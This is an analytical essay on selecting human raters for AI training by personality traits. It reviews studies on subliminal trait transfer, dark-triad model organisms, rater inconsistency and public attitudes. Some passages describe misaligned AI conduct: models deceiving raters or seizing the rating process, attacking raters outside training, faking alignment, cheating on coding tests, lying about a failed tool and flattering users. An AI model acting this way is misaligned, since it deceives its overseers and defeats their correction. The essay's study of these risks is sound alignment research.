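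### Can a judge's disposition reach the model?

Two experiments from 2026 traced how a preference passed from judge to model under much tighter control, using AI judges instead of people. Both built on earlier findings of subliminal learning, in which a model picks up another model's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait.

Magistrali, Berdoz and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Signals in Preference Labels*, had one model continue lists of numbers. A second copy of the same model, told to love a particular animal, judged which lists it preferred. After training on these preferences, the first model was more likely to name that animal as its favourite. When the researchers swapped the preference labels, it became less likely to do so. In some cases, a second round of training strengthened the effect. However, the researchers selected each pair by comparing this second copy's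 scores with those of a neutral judge, which isolates the bias in a way that ordinary rating does not.

Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, dropped that comparison and used the judge's full score as the reward, in a common form of reinforcement learning. They broke the transfer into stages much like the links of the chain above. The trait must show in the judge's scores, it must favour outputs that move the model, the movement must build up over training, and it must reach the answers the model gives. To a first approximation, how far one step of training moves two models apart, when they start out identical but have different judges, depends on a covariance:

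Cov(d, k)

For each output, d is how much more one judge favours it than the other judge does, and k is how much reinforcing that output shifts the model's own preference. If d and k are unrelated, the model doesn't pick up the judge's trait in that step, however strong the trait is.

Of 48 combinations of model, judge, type of output and pair of animals, 17 showed a clear transfer. Removing only the difference between the two judges' rewards made the transfer disappear. The effects were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%, and in several combinations the animal the model actually named hardly changed. Kim and Choi then repeated the procedure with judges that preferred rude, harsh or persuasive answers, and found that undesirable dispositions could also transfer to the model's answers.

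They detected no transfer from judges built on a different family of models, which had the same preference but expressed it in their scores for other outputs. This is mildly reassuring about human raters, who have even less in common with the model's network. A rater's spite probably can't reach the model through meaningless numbers, only through spiteful answers, which a developer has some chance of noticing.

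### Does narrow training spread to wider conduct?

Even a badly chosen pool of raters will reward spite on only a small part of the data. The damage is limited if the model learns something equally narrow, such as "be harsh about cheating business partners", but much greater if it becomes a harsher character in general. Two studies from 2026 are relevant, one on bad conduct and one on good, though neither selected raters by trait.

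Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026), in *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, gave questionnaires, moral dilemmas and games to 318 people. Those with higher Machiavellianism scores were more willing to endorse harm for a greater good. The researchers then tried to produce the same profiles in language models by training them on items from standard personality tests with the most extreme answer filled in, such as strong agreement with a callous statement. The training set for Machiavellianism had 36 items, and the one combining it with narcissism and psychopathy had about 140. The team trained each of seven models in eight ways, four towards dark traits and four away from them, which gave 56 models.

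They tested the models with a personality questionnaire that shared no items with the training data, and with dilemmas and opportunities to lie. When a dilemma offered a harmful act that nearly every moral theory would reject, untrained models endorsed it 22.3% of the time, and models trained on the combined set endorsed it 44.3% of the time. When the harm served a greater good, endorsement rose from 49.6% to 71.9%. The number of self-serving lies rose from 1.03 to 1.44 out of three. Training on the opposite answers lowered the models' dark-trait scores.

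Training on a few dozen answers changed the models' conduct a lot, but some of the shift may be due to the answer format. The models had overfitted to the short answers in the training data, which made them less useful in general, and the tests also required short answers. The training was also far more direct than rating, because learning to declare strong agreement with callous statements gives a model an explicit description of a character. A rater's choice between two answers about a tax return carries hardly any information about character.

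OpenAI's experiment is closer to how developers train models. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues listed fifteen beneficial traits, including truthfulness, caution about irreversible harm and openness to correction. A language model wrote realistic conversations in twelve fields that tested these traits under pressure, each with criteria for a good answer. The team then replaced 5% of a model's ordinary reinforcement learning data with these conversations and compared it with a model trained for the same amount without these conversations.

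The model with the 5% did better on 44 of 53 separate tests of safety and benefit, and its average improvement across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points. The improvement was statistically significant on 30 tests, and three showed a significant decline. In a stricter version, all the new conversations were about health and none of the tests were. The model still did better on 17 of 19 tests. For example, its score for not cheating on impossible coding tasks rose from 13.6% to 40%.

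In one control, the researchers kept the same conversations but rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions, and found no significant improvement on any of ten tests. Rewarding the beneficial traits improved seven of them. This matters especially for raters because the difference came from the standard of judgment rather than the choice of topics. Rewarding the beneficial traits also increased refusals, from 1.5% to 2.7% in everyday conversations and from 13.2% to 23.9% on the safety tests. Greater caution doesn't explain the whole gain, because the model also did better on 19 of 20 tests when the researchers counted only questions that both models answered.

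Although 5% of the data can improve a model's character, it doesn't follow that 5% of raters can ruin it. OpenAI's 5% was a separate block of conversations with a consistent standard. Bad raters scattered through a pool judge the same kinds of request as the other raters, who outvote them. The two cases are comparable when bad raters are the only ones judging a topic, like the specialist in hostage negotiation. The health experiment suggests that what a model learns on one topic might affect its behavior on others, though the experiment tested only good conduct and used written criteria instead of human choices.

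### Errors that every rater makes

Selecting raters helps only to the extent that they differ. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long argued that advanced AI is likely to kill everyone, holds that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", and that a system which learned to maximise their ratings perfectly would be lethal. *On the lethality of biased human reward ratings* is a discussion between someone who defends this claim and someone who doubts it.

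The defender argues that ratings differ from what people really want, sometimes enormously. When they differ in training, a model that aims for high ratings scores higher than one that aims for what people want, so training favours the first. Once such a model is capable enough, its surest way to get high ratings may be to deceive the raters or seize control of the rating process. On this view, choosing raters by personality test doesn't change the problem, because even kind and careful people can't see everything.

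Suppose that raters approve 12% of dangerous answers, 10 percentage points because of errors that everyone makes and 2 because of some raters' traits. Selecting raters perfectly for these traits would lower the figure to 10%. Further training might then steer the model towards the dangerous answers that raters still approve, which would undo some of the gain.

The doubter asks why slightly inaccurate ratings should be catastrophic. The defender agrees that they wouldn't be if the errors were small everywhere. The doubter then suggests that a model early in training, before it understands how people rate it, would learn simpler rules, such as not hurting people, and might keep them. The defender responds with the example of a model that doesn't attack simulated people in training because the real raters would disapprove. Outside training, the model can get at the real raters, and the same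 reasoning leads it to attack.

The defender's scenario requires a model that represents the rating process accurately and organises its behaviour around it, and training may or may not produce such a model. But the objection seems right about where selecting raters stops working. In the booking example, honest and careful users would also have rewarded the lie, because they couldn't see that the tool had failed. Giving raters more information, or better help with checking, directly addresses errors they all share. Selection can still reduce errors that vary between raters, such as missing a visible flaw.

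Spite is a partial exception, because the Center on Long-Term Risk's argument for reducing it applies mainly to worlds where alignment has already failed. If shared errors leave an AI with the wrong goals, it still matters whether those goals include hurting people. An AI indifferent to humans might bargain with them or with other AIs, but a spiteful one has less reason to. Removing spite from the feedback could reduce the worst outcomes even if it did nothing to prevent the alignment failure.

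Whether a rater's traits change the risk depends on whether early training has a lasting effect on the system's goals. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers two possibilities. If a system's early tendencies become its final goals, less spiteful feedback helps only if developers can predict which tendencies will last. If the final goals depend only on what training rewards and on the network's built-in leanings, less spiteful feedback helps unless those leanings favour a system that pretends to share the aims of its training. The group is not confident that such feedback would help in either case, and continues the work partly because some of the measures would be cheap.

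OpenAI's study offers a little evidence that good conduct can last through harmful training. Jagadeesh and colleagues trained models to give bad medical advice and measured how much their behaviour worsened in other areas. On a general test of misalignment scored from 0 to 1, the score of the model with beneficial-trait training fell by 0.08, and the comparison model's fell by 0.36. But the comparison model had not been through reinforcement learning, so the resilience may come from reinforcement learning in general rather than from the traits it rewarded.

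## Do measured traits predict how people rate?

To find out whether a trait changes ratings, researchers have to measure it in people who also rate AI outputs, and few have done both. Most of the evidence comes from research on why people disagree about harmful or offensive text, so it covers moral values and attitudes much better than honesty or spite.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is one of two especially useful datasets. It links ratings of chatbot answers to profiles of the 1,500 people who gave them, which cover their backgrounds, their use of AI and how they want it to behave. Each person wrote their own prompts, saw answers from up to four models, and rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", which the software recorded as a score from 1 to 100.

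The other dataset measures psychology more directly. For *PluriHarms*, Li, Mire and colleagues (2026) had 100 people in the US score the same 150 requests to a chatbot for harm, from 0 to 100. Most were deliberately borderline. The raters also answered 60 survey questions, which gave 21 psychological scores covering moral concerns, life values, empathy, imagination and familiarity with AI.

### Do raters agree with themselves?

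Ghafouri and colleagues used both datasets to check whether people give similar scores to similar things. They counted a gap of 15 points or more as an inconsistency.

The paper found 683 pairs of near-duplicates in PRISM that were rated by the same person, and 136 of them (20%) had inconsistent ratings. One rater scored the same polite reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. But only 65 of the 136 pairs contained the same answer twice, and only 44 contained the same answer twice from the same model. An appendix gives a much higher rate, 55% of about 44,000 pairs. Each of PRISM's 8,011 conversations opened with up to four answers to the same prompt, enough for 48,000 pairs, so the appendix probably counts pairs of different answers, which people are supposed to score differently.

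The researchers judged that in 25 of the 44 strict cases, the rater had no real preference and just gave a number. In 14, the rater seemed to have made up a preference on the spot. For instance, a neutral answer about Kanye West could look balanced one day and evasive the next. Four cases looked like mistakes, and one like a real but unsettled opinion. These are interpretations, since nobody asked the raters. Eighteen of the 44 cases were greetings, thanks and the like, where a random score does little harm.

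Nobody in PluriHarms rated the same request twice, so Ghafouri and colleagues compared seven pairs of similar requests. Three pairs asked for the same thing in different words, and 16.7% of the time a rater's two scores differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. In each of the other four pairs, a single researcher judged one request to be worse than the other. Raters scored that request as less harmful by more than 15 points 7.9% of the time.

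In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026) found similar noise within a single sitting. They brought back 530 of PRISM's raters two years later and had them talk to four models at once, then score and rank them. The highest-scoring model also ranked first only 68.8% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Yet 92% of the raters agreed that what they wrote in 2023 about how AI should behave still reflected their preferences. General preferences may be more stable than individual ratings, though people also find it easy to agree with their own past statements.

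### Removing inconsistent raters

Unreliable raters would matter less if their errors cancelled out. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that they don't, using a broader measure of inconsistency. They sorted the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm, and calculated a ratio for each rater and theme:

inconsistency ratio = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / average variance of equally many of the rater's scores picked at random

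Variance measures how spread out the scores are. A ratio near 1 means the rater's scores vary as much within the theme as across unrelated requests, while a ratio well below 1 means the rater gives similar scores to requests on the same theme.

Raters with ratios below the median scored requests 13.19 points higher for harm than the rest. The correlation between a rater's ratio and average harm score was −0.65, so less consistent raters, who had higher ratios, also tended to be more permissive. The paper states that filtering out inconsistent raters raises mean harm ratings and changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests.

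The 13-point gap is between the two halves of the pool, so dropping the inconsistent half would raise the pool's average by only about 6.6 points. To compare verdicts, the researchers simulated panels of five raters, counting a score above 50 as a vote for "harmful". Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels drawn from the consistent half reached a different verdict on 17 of the 150 requests (11.3%), and panels drawn from the inconsistent half did so on 11. The paper's 18.6% seems to come from adding the two counts, since 28 out of 150 is 18.7%. Removing half the raters at random would also change some borderline verdicts, but the paper doesn't report how many.

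It is also unclear whether the consistent raters are better. PluriHarms contains requests at every level of harm, so scores within a theme ought to vary. A question about preventing self-injury and a request for ways to inflict it both concern self-harm, but a discerning rater will score them far apart. Someone who gives 95 to anything that mentions self-harm gets a low ratio and a high average. Some raters who count as inconsistent on this measure may be reading more closely.

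### Can background or questionnaires identify these raters?

Ghafouri and colleagues tested whether raters' profiles predicted their ratios. They tried race, gender, sexual orientation, age, education, income, politics, religion, social media use and experience of online abuse, plus three combined psychological scores. None was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and the estimated effects were tiny. Differences between raters accounted for only about 11% of the unexplained variation in the ratio, while differences between themes accounted for about half, so how consistent a person is can depend on the subject.

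This makes it unlikely that a developer could screen out inconsistent raters with a simple questionnaire, but the sample was only 97 people. A simple test on a sample that size has an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of about 0.28, and would usually miss one of 0.1 or 0.2. The questionnaires also didn't measure conscientiousness, the trait most people would expect to matter.

Ghafouri and colleagues recommend checking raters' behavior by repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 others in between. They recommend using at least 15 to 20 repeats to judge any one person, and estimate that the repeats add $250 to a $5,000 job. Repeats may well find erratic raters whom background and questionnaires miss. The evidence for this is indirect, though, because the ratio associated with permissive scoring was based on different requests on the same theme, and nobody has shown that it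 identifies the same people as repeated items do.

Raters can also be unreliable in ways other than inconsistency. A spiteful rater could prefer the crueller answer every time, and so give the same ratings when comparisons are repeated. The failure of questionnaires to predict inconsistency therefore doesn't show whether they can predict spite or dishonesty.

### Attitudes, values and judgments of harm

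The strongest correlations between raters' psychology and their ratings come from an older study of offensive language. Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Annotators with Attitudes*, had 641 Americans rate 15 social media posts for how offensive and how racist they were. The participants then filled in questionnaires about their beliefs and character. Five of the posts expressed prejudice against Black people, and these are the correlations with the ratings of those five:

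| Measure | Rated offensive | Rated racist |
|---|---|---|
| Racist beliefs | −0.51 | −0.57 |
| Belief that hate speech does harm | 0.45 | 0.53 |
| Support for unrestricted offensive speech | −0.39 | −0.47 |
| Altruism | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Conservative politics | −0.37 | −0.44 |
| Empathy | 0.29 | 0.29 |

These effects are large by the standards of psychology. But the best predictor, the racism scale, measures nearly the same thing as the rating task. The scale measures denial of racial inequality, and one of the posts says that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal", so someone who agrees with the post will naturally not call it racist.

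Altruism and empathy are broader traits, so their correlations matter more for trait selection. Those correlations could still be inflated, because people who want to appear kind can both condemn the posts and describe themselves as altruistic. People also filled out the questionnaires after rating, so having just condemned five racist posts may have affected how they described themselves.

A second study by the same team was more like ordinary rating work. It had 173 raters and 571 posts, with six raters for each post and one question per attitude instead of a full scale. Racist beliefs still predicted lower ratings of offensiveness and racism, but the standardised coefficients were only −0.13 and −0.19. Altruism and empathy no longer had significant effects on ratings of anti-Black posts. It is hard to say how much of the drop from the first study is real. One-question measures are noisy,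 which weakens correlations, and the first study averaged each person's ratings over several posts, which strengthens them.

The relationship between attitudes and ratings also depended on the type of text. People who valued tradition tended to rate swearing as more offensive (r = 0.25) and anti-Black posts as less offensive (r = −0.21). A developer selecting raters for sensitivity to offence would therefore have to specify which type of offensive text it meant.

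Li and colleagues found much weaker relationships in PluriHarms. Raters' demographic and psychological characteristics together explained 2.3% of the variation in harm scores. Letting the effect of one characteristic depend on another, so that prosocial attitudes could matter more among educated raters, for example, raised this to 6.9%. Features of the requests, such as whether they involved harm to children, explained 27.3%.

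If harm scores have a standard deviation of 30 points and the model explains 2.3% of their variance, its predictions for different raters have a standard deviation of about 4.6 points. Hiring the half of applicants with the highest predictions would then raise the average score by a little under 4 points.

Even this may overstate the effect. The analysis treated each rater's 150 scores as independent, although they came from one person, so the sample for questions about people is really 100. With 100 people and 13 characteristics, chance alone would explain about 13% of the differences between raters' averages. If those differences make up a sixth of all the variation in scores, chance accounts for about 2.2% of the total variation, which is nearly the whole effect. Li and colleagues report that people with more experience of online abuse gave higher harm scores and that educated, male and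 liberal raters gave lower ones. These findings need to be tested in a larger sample before anyone uses them to select raters.

Raters agreed much more on clearly harmful requests, which averaged 92 out of 100, and clearly harmless ones, which averaged 6.6, than on those in between. If raters' characteristics affect their ratings, they probably do so mainly in the middle of the scale, at least among people who passed the attention checks.

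Demographic group is also a poor substitute for measuring psychology. Among the 550 raters in *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, people in every demographic group chose the action that showed a given trait at about the same rate. A regression in *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment* (2026) estimated that women rated content 1.5 points less harmful than men did, with a confidence interval from 3.5 points less to 0.4 more. Asking people to discuss something controversial raised harm ratings by 6 points, with a narrower interval of 5.2 to 6.9. Some of the group comparisons were too uncertain to be useful, with intervals more than 20 points wide.

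A richer profile helps somewhat. Kirk and colleagues gave the language model GPT-4o each person's demographics, stated values and wishes for AI, along with that person's conversations with the four models. It picked the person's favourite of the four 40.1% of the time, compared with 25% expected by chance. Some of the improvement must come from general preferences, since some of the models were more popular than others.

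### Reasoning ability

Only one of these studies tested a trait as a way to choose raters for RLHF, and it had only ten participants. In *Governance Challenges in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Alsagheer, Kamal and colleagues (2025) gave the participants, who all had university degrees, a 20-question test of rationality, meaning the ability to reason carefully and resist tempting wrong answers. The participants then judged whether GPT-4 had answered 25 similar multiple-choice questions correctly, and also evaluated 25 questions that GPT-4 had written.

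People with high rationality scores gave the same judgment on a second round 92% of the time, compared with 45% for people with low scores. High scorers disagreed with the expert's answers 8% of the time, compared with 34% for low scorers. If these differences were real, they would justify testing every applicant.

We have good reasons to doubt this result. The paper doesn't say how many of the ten people were in each group. It first describes the groups by their test scores but later calls them legal experts and members of the general population, in which case professional training could explain the result. One psychology PhD student supplied all the expert answers. The low scorers also repeated their own right-or-wrong judgments only 45% of the time, which is odd because they were right about two thirds of the time and flipping a coin would give the same judgment 50% of the time.

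The task also nearly guarantees some relationship, because people who can solve reasoning puzzles are better at marking solutions to them. This supports giving raters a test that resembles the work, as OpenAI did in 2022. It doesn't show that rational people are better at noticing manipulation, or that they would penalise it if they noticed it.

### Traits and track records

Forecasting offers a better comparison between choosing people by their traits and choosing them by their past work. The Good Judgment Project, led by the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, recruited thousands of volunteers to estimate the probability of political and economic events in a tournament that a US intelligence research agency ran from 2011 to 2015. The organisers scored each forecast by the squared gap between the probability and the outcome. In the simplest version of this score, a forecast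 of 80% gets a penalty of 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't.

Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015), in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*, followed 743 forecasters over two years and 199 events. Scores on tests of intelligence and political knowledge each correlated with accuracy at roughly 0.2, and scores on a questionnaire about open-minded thinking correlated at about 0.1. How often people updated their forecasts correlated at about 0.5, but this could not have been measured at recruitment because it happened during the tournament. The volunteers were cleverer and better informed than the general public, and their narrower range of scores probably made the tests look less useful than they would be in a mixed group.

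Past accuracy predicted later accuracy far better than any of the tests did. Tetlock and Gardner's book *Superforecasting* (2015) reports a correlation of about 0.65 between a forecaster's accuracy in one year and the next. The project called the top 2% each year "superforecasters", and about 70% of them kept that status the following year. Some of this persistence may be because the project put superforecasters in teams with one another, which helps accuracy.

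Hiring the top half of applicants on a measure that has a correlation of 0.2 with accuracy raises average accuracy by about 0.16 standard deviations. A measure with a correlation of 0.65 raises it by 0.52. An organisation that has a year of someone's scored forecasts would gain little by also asking how open-minded they are.

The same pattern may hold for ratings. Li and colleagues had GPT-4.1 predict people's harm scores. Its predictions were off by an average of 19.6 points when it was given examples of a person's earlier scores, and by 25.4 when it was given the average rater's scores instead. The error was 23.3 when it was given a summary of the person's values, which the model had written from the same kind of examples. The earlier scores were therefore more predictive than the summary, though part of their advantage may come from showing how freely a person uses high numbers.

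Track records only measure judgments that can be checked. A developer can check whether a rater noticed a false number of presidential electors, just as a forecast can be compared with the outcome, but no such check can show whether a rater was right to prefer a gentler answer to a grieving user. Track records also take time to build and, like work samples, reveal little about conduct that is rare or easy to hide. Trait tests, if they are useful at all, are most likely to help with new applicants and with conduct of that kind.

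### Has anyone followed a trait into a trained model?

The closest study with human raters, *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment* (2025), compared social groups. In it, 1,095 people in the US and Germany rated model answers for toxicity, stereotyping, helpfulness and other qualities. Language models trained on different groups' preferences behaved differently, which shows that the choice of raters can affect a model. How the researchers collected and combined the ratings also mattered. Keeping raters' disagreements in the data reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote did, and a five-point scale reduced it about 22% more than a yes-or-no question.

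Kirk and colleagues found that adapting a model to individual raters helped only slightly. They trained one model on PRISM's pooled ratings and another that also adapted to each person's own ratings. After seeing one answer from each of four models, people chose the personalised model's answer 31.8% of the time and the pooled model's 28.5%. When they scored whole conversations, the personalised model led by only 1.46 points out of 100. PRISM has about 45 ratings per person, which may be too few to learn much about any one person's preferences. Still, on ordinary topics, most of what the models learned seems to have been common to all raters.

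Both trained models flattered people and agreed with them more than the original model did, by half a point on a ten-point scale. People gave higher ratings to conversations with more flattery and agreement, even after the researchers adjusted for length. Selecting raters for a trait would reduce this problem only if people with that trait were less susceptible to flattery, which the experiment didn't test.

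An older simulation measured how the quality of the judge affects the behavior of the trained system. *The Expertise Problem* (Daniels-Koch and Freedman, 2022) trained simple virtual robots on feedback from four artificial teachers, each reliable in a different area. On a walking task, the average final score was 259 when a teacher was picked at random for each comparison and 890 when the most expert teacher was picked. But the teachers were formulas, and the programmers knew exactly how expert each one was. The simulation shows how much a developer could gain by knowing which raters are reliable, but not whether any test can identify them.

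The best-supported predictors of how people rate are their attitudes to the specific subject, such as beliefs about race when judging racist posts. These attitudes make poor selection criteria because people disagree about many of them. One study found moderate support for altruism and empathy as predictors, but its follow-up found none. The evidence on rationality comes from ten people. Broad moral values, and openness as PluriHarms measured it, have at most a small effect on harm scores.

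None of these studies tested whether honesty, spite, sadism or psychopathy predicts how people rate AI outputs. Conscientiousness has hardly been tested either. *MFTCXplain* (2025), a collection of labelled hate speech in several languages, gave its annotators a standard personality test that includes conscientiousness, but left its effect on the labels to future work. Three of the languages also had only one annotator each, so the effect of the annotator's personality can't be separated from the effect of the language.

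Adding the right questionnaire to existing datasets still wouldn't show whether the rarest traits predict ratings, because too few raters would have them. At a prevalence of 2%, a group of 100 raters would include about two people with psychopathy. Researchers would have to screen thousands of people, or recruit high scorers deliberately, and then show those high scorers the kind of answer that a cruel person might prefer. Apparently nobody has yet measured a psychological trait in human raters, trained separate models on the choices of high and low scorers, and compared how the models behave.

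## Which traits would people of differing views all want in a rater?

A trait that changes ratings is only worth selecting for if people with different politics, religions and cultures want raters to have it. A developer can check this by asking:

- Does a large majority in every major political, religious and cultural group want raters to have the trait?
- Is more of it always better, or only up to a point?
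- Does the test for it favour one side, even if the trait itself doesn't?

If more of a trait is better only up to a point, the developer can still turn away people who have far too little of it. If the test for a trait favours one side, someone may be able to rewrite the test. But a better test won't help if a large group doesn't want raters to have the trait at all.

There don't seem to be any surveys of the traits the public wants in AI raters. The closest evidence comes from surveys of what people value in general or want to teach their children. These are only a rough guide, because a parent may want a child to be obedient but not want that trait in a rater.

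### Honesty and low sadism

Honesty probably has the widest support. In a Pew Research Center survey described by Baptist News Global, US parents thought it much more important to pass on honesty, ethical behaviour and hard work than their religion or politics. That result is for parents overall, not for each political or religious group, but probably no such group wants dishonest raters.

Honesty in a rater can mean two things. One is honesty about the work, such as reporting a real judgment and admitting to not having checked a fact. More of this is always better. The other is a preference for blunt answers from the model, and honest people will disagree about that. For example, if a user asks whether her father suffered before he died, some will prefer an answer that is gentler than the medical record supports. A developer should therefore test for honesty about the work and decide separately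 how tactful the model should be.

The choice of questionnaire matters too. The HEXACO inventory, a standard personality test, scores honesty together with modesty and lack of greed, so an honest applicant who loves expensive cars could lose points on it.

Hardly anyone would defend hiring raters who enjoy cruelty, and no rater could enjoy it too little. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that some people with malevolent traits approve of their own urges and see empathy as weakness. But the criterion requires agreement across political, religious and cultural groups, and people who enjoy cruelty don't form such a group.

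A poorly worded test for sadism could favour one political side. A question about enjoying fights or hunting would wrongly flag boxing fans and deer hunters who have no wish to make anyone suffer. The limited evidence on dark traits and politics is reassuring. Stanovich and Toplak, in *Trust and Contested Beliefs*, surveyed 682 US adults and found no significant correlation between political ideology and a combined score for psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism, although liberals scored higher on Machiavellianism alone. The combined score leaves out sadism, but the dark traits tend to be correlated.

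### Empathy, agreeableness and impartial concern

Most Americans value empathy, but a sizeable minority distrust it. In 2025 the Public Religion Research Institute (PRRI), a polling organisation, asked US adults to choose between two statements. About 80% chose the one describing empathy as a moral value that underpins a healthy society, and 16% chose the one calling it a "dangerous emotion", according to Axios' *Empathy is the new Christian battleground* (2025). One in four Republicans called it dangerous, as did 14% of independents and 8% of Democrats, Baptist News Global reports. The 16% may be too low, because choosing the second statement also meant agreeing that empathy gets in the way of a society guided by "God's truth", which left people with secular doubts about empathy without a good option.

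An older survey, by Pew Research Center (2014), found a similar split when it asked Americans which qualities are important to teach children. According to Deseret News' *The fascinating difference between liberal and conservative parents*, 86% of consistent liberals but only 56% of consistent conservatives said empathy for others was important. Yet at least three quarters of every ideological group valued "helping others", so conservatives who place less value on empathy evidently don't object to kindness. A developer that asked the public about "empathetic raters" might get answers split along partisan lines. It might find broader agreement if it asked about raters who mark down an answer that mocks someone in distress.

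Agreement about a trait can also change. Religion in Public's *Why The Right Wing Freakout about Empathy?* (2026) suggests two reasons for hostility to empathy. The theological reason is that people who believe temptation often comes in disguise may distrust an emotion that draws them towards others' views. The electoral reason is that Republicans need high turnout from white evangelicals, a shrinking part of the electorate, so they have an interest in keeping their support. If the electoral explanation is right, a trait can become controversial within a few years, and a developer would have to repeat its survey periodically.

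More empathy isn't always better. A user might say that he is sick with worry about his marriage and ask how to get access to his wife's messages. A very empathetic rater may side with him and forget his wife, who isn't in the conversation. Excluding people with almost no empathy is easier to justify than hiring the most empathetic.

Agreeableness, one of the five traits in the most widely used model of personality, has this problem in a worse form. Agreeable people are trusting, cooperative and polite, and they avoid conflict. Those are good qualities in a colleague, but a rater sometimes has to give bad marks to confident, friendly answers. People who all wanted agreeable raters might also mean different things by it, since getting along with others can involve both tolerance and deference. Pew's survey found that 88% of consistent liberals and 41% of consistent conservatives thought tolerance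 important to teach, while 35% of consistent liberals and 67% of consistent conservatives said the same of obedience. An agreeableness test could therefore favour either side, depending on whether its questions emphasised tolerance or deference.

Impartial concern means caring about people's welfare regardless of who they are. Most people would presumably want this from a rater at work, who shouldn't approve worse medical advice for foreigners than for compatriots. But impartial concern is contested as a general view of morality, because many religious and cultural traditions teach that people owe more to their family, community or country than to strangers. A rater who completely rejected such special duties might mark down an answer that helps a mother save for her son's education, on the grounds that the money would do more good elsewhere.

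People expect judges to treat everyone alike in court but accept that they may favour their own children at home. A developer should therefore test whether applicants rate the same answer differently when the user's nationality or religion changes. Asking applicants whether they would give a kidney to a stranger would instead measure their views on impartiality in private life, which people dispute.

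### Vengefulness and retributive justice

A test for vengefulness could reject people for holding a common view of justice, even though vengefulness looks as plainly bad as sadism. Retributivism is the view that wrongdoers deserve punishment, so their suffering is good in itself, even if it deters no one. According to *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, another essay from the Effective Altruism Forum, research shows that most people's intuitions about punishment are at least partly retributive. The essay adds that most people want to punish only a fairly small set of serious wrongdoers, and don't want their suffering to be extreme or permanent.

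Those limits separate retributivism from revenge. A retributivist thinks punishment should fit the crime, so he has reason to condemn revenge that goes too far or hits the wrong person. In the case of the user whose business partner cheated him, a retributivist rater may well want to see the partner in court, but he has reason to object to a plan to wreck the partner's marriage, because it would also hurt the partner's wife, who did nothing. A question such as "Do people who do terrible things deserve to suffer?" can't distinguish this rater from a vengeful one.

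A question about enjoying others' suffering could touch on religious doctrine if the sufferers are sinners. In a poll of more than 3,000 US adults, nearly 57% said that hell is a literal place of eternal punishment, according to Christianity Daily's *62% of Americans Believe Jesus Will Return; 57% Believe Hell Is Real*. *Two sources of human misalignment* quotes the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that "the blessed will rejoice in the punishment of the wicked". Questions about innocent victims avoid this overlap with doctrine.

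Believing in hell is different from wanting to build one, but some people do want to. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* reports a survey of 3,082 adults in six countries, of whom 1,084 met its criteria for inclusion. It counted people who gave all of these answers:

- If there were no hell, people ought to build one where the wicked would suffer terribly and without end.
- The most evil people should suffer unbearable pain "forever", the longest option on offer.
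- At least 1% of humanity deserves this.

They made up 11–14% of respondents in the US, the UK and Pakistan, and 19–25% in China, Saudi Arabia and Turkey. A country's main religion doesn't explain the pattern, since Pakistan is mostly Muslim and the survey classes China as mostly atheist or agnostic. People answer abstract hypotheticals unreliably, and many respondents contradicted themselves, so the survey required three consistent answers.

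If the numbers are even roughly right, extreme retributive views are too common for a developer to dismiss as fringe. Screening out people who hold them would reject about one American in eight and perhaps one person in four or five elsewhere. These views are also a poor proxy for sadism. Wanting to create hell correlated at only 0.25 with scores on a sadism scale, so the two share about 6% of their variance.

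A safer test would check whether applicants reject conduct that retributivists also condemn. The developer could show applicants pairs of answers, one suggesting a proportionate response, such as reporting a fraud to the police, and the other suggesting excessive revenge. Applicants who usually choose the proportionate response would pass, however little they believe in forgiveness. To check for bias, the developer could compare the scores of people who support long prison sentences with those of people who oppose them.

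The least vengeful applicants aren't necessarily the best raters. Someone with no wish to see wrongdoers punished might prefer an answer that urges a victim of domestic violence to forgive and drop the charges. There is therefore a strong case for excluding the most vengeful applicants, but only a weak one for hiring the least vengeful.

### Open-minded thinking and the word "belief"

Psychologists use the term "actively open-minded thinking" for a willingness to consider other opinions, take contrary evidence seriously and wait for the evidence before drawing a conclusion. The trait seems ideal for a rater and neutral between left and right, or believers and atheists, though some tests for it have been unfair to religious people.

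In *Actively Open-Minded Thinking and Its Measurement*, Stanovich and Toplak (2023) explain how they discovered this in work published in 2019. Several other teams had found correlations of about −0.6 to −0.7 between open-minded thinking and religiosity, while Stanovich and Toplak had found −0.25 to −0.40 in more than a dozen of their own studies. The other teams had used short versions of the questionnaire, with seven or eight questions, at least half of which asked whether people should revise their beliefs in response to evidence. Such questions made up only 24–30% of the longer versions.

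Stanovich and Toplak suspected that the word "belief" was inflating the correlation. A secular person who reads that beliefs should always change with new evidence may think of something trivial, such as preferring Pepsi to Coke, and agree. A religious person may think of God and find the statement much harder to agree with. An experiment confirmed that the word affected highly religious people differently and inflated the correlation. When another group of researchers replaced "belief" with "opinion", the correlation weakened from −0.42 to −0.20. Stanovich and Toplak now put the true correlation between −0.20 and −0.30.

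Suppose a developer hires the top half of applicants on such a test. If scores have a correlation of −0.65 with religiosity, the people it hires will on average be about half a standard deviation less religious than the applicants as a whole. If the correlation is −0.25, the gap is 0.2 standard deviations. Questions without the word "belief" had less of this bias and predicted superstition and belief in conspiracy theories just as well.

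Other questions were more obviously slanted. One, taken from a standard personality test, asked whether people should look to religious authorities on moral issues, and disagreeing counted as open-minded. No question asked the same about secular authorities, such as university bioethicists. Stanovich and Toplak dropped these questions some years ago, and their new 13-question scale avoids the word "belief".

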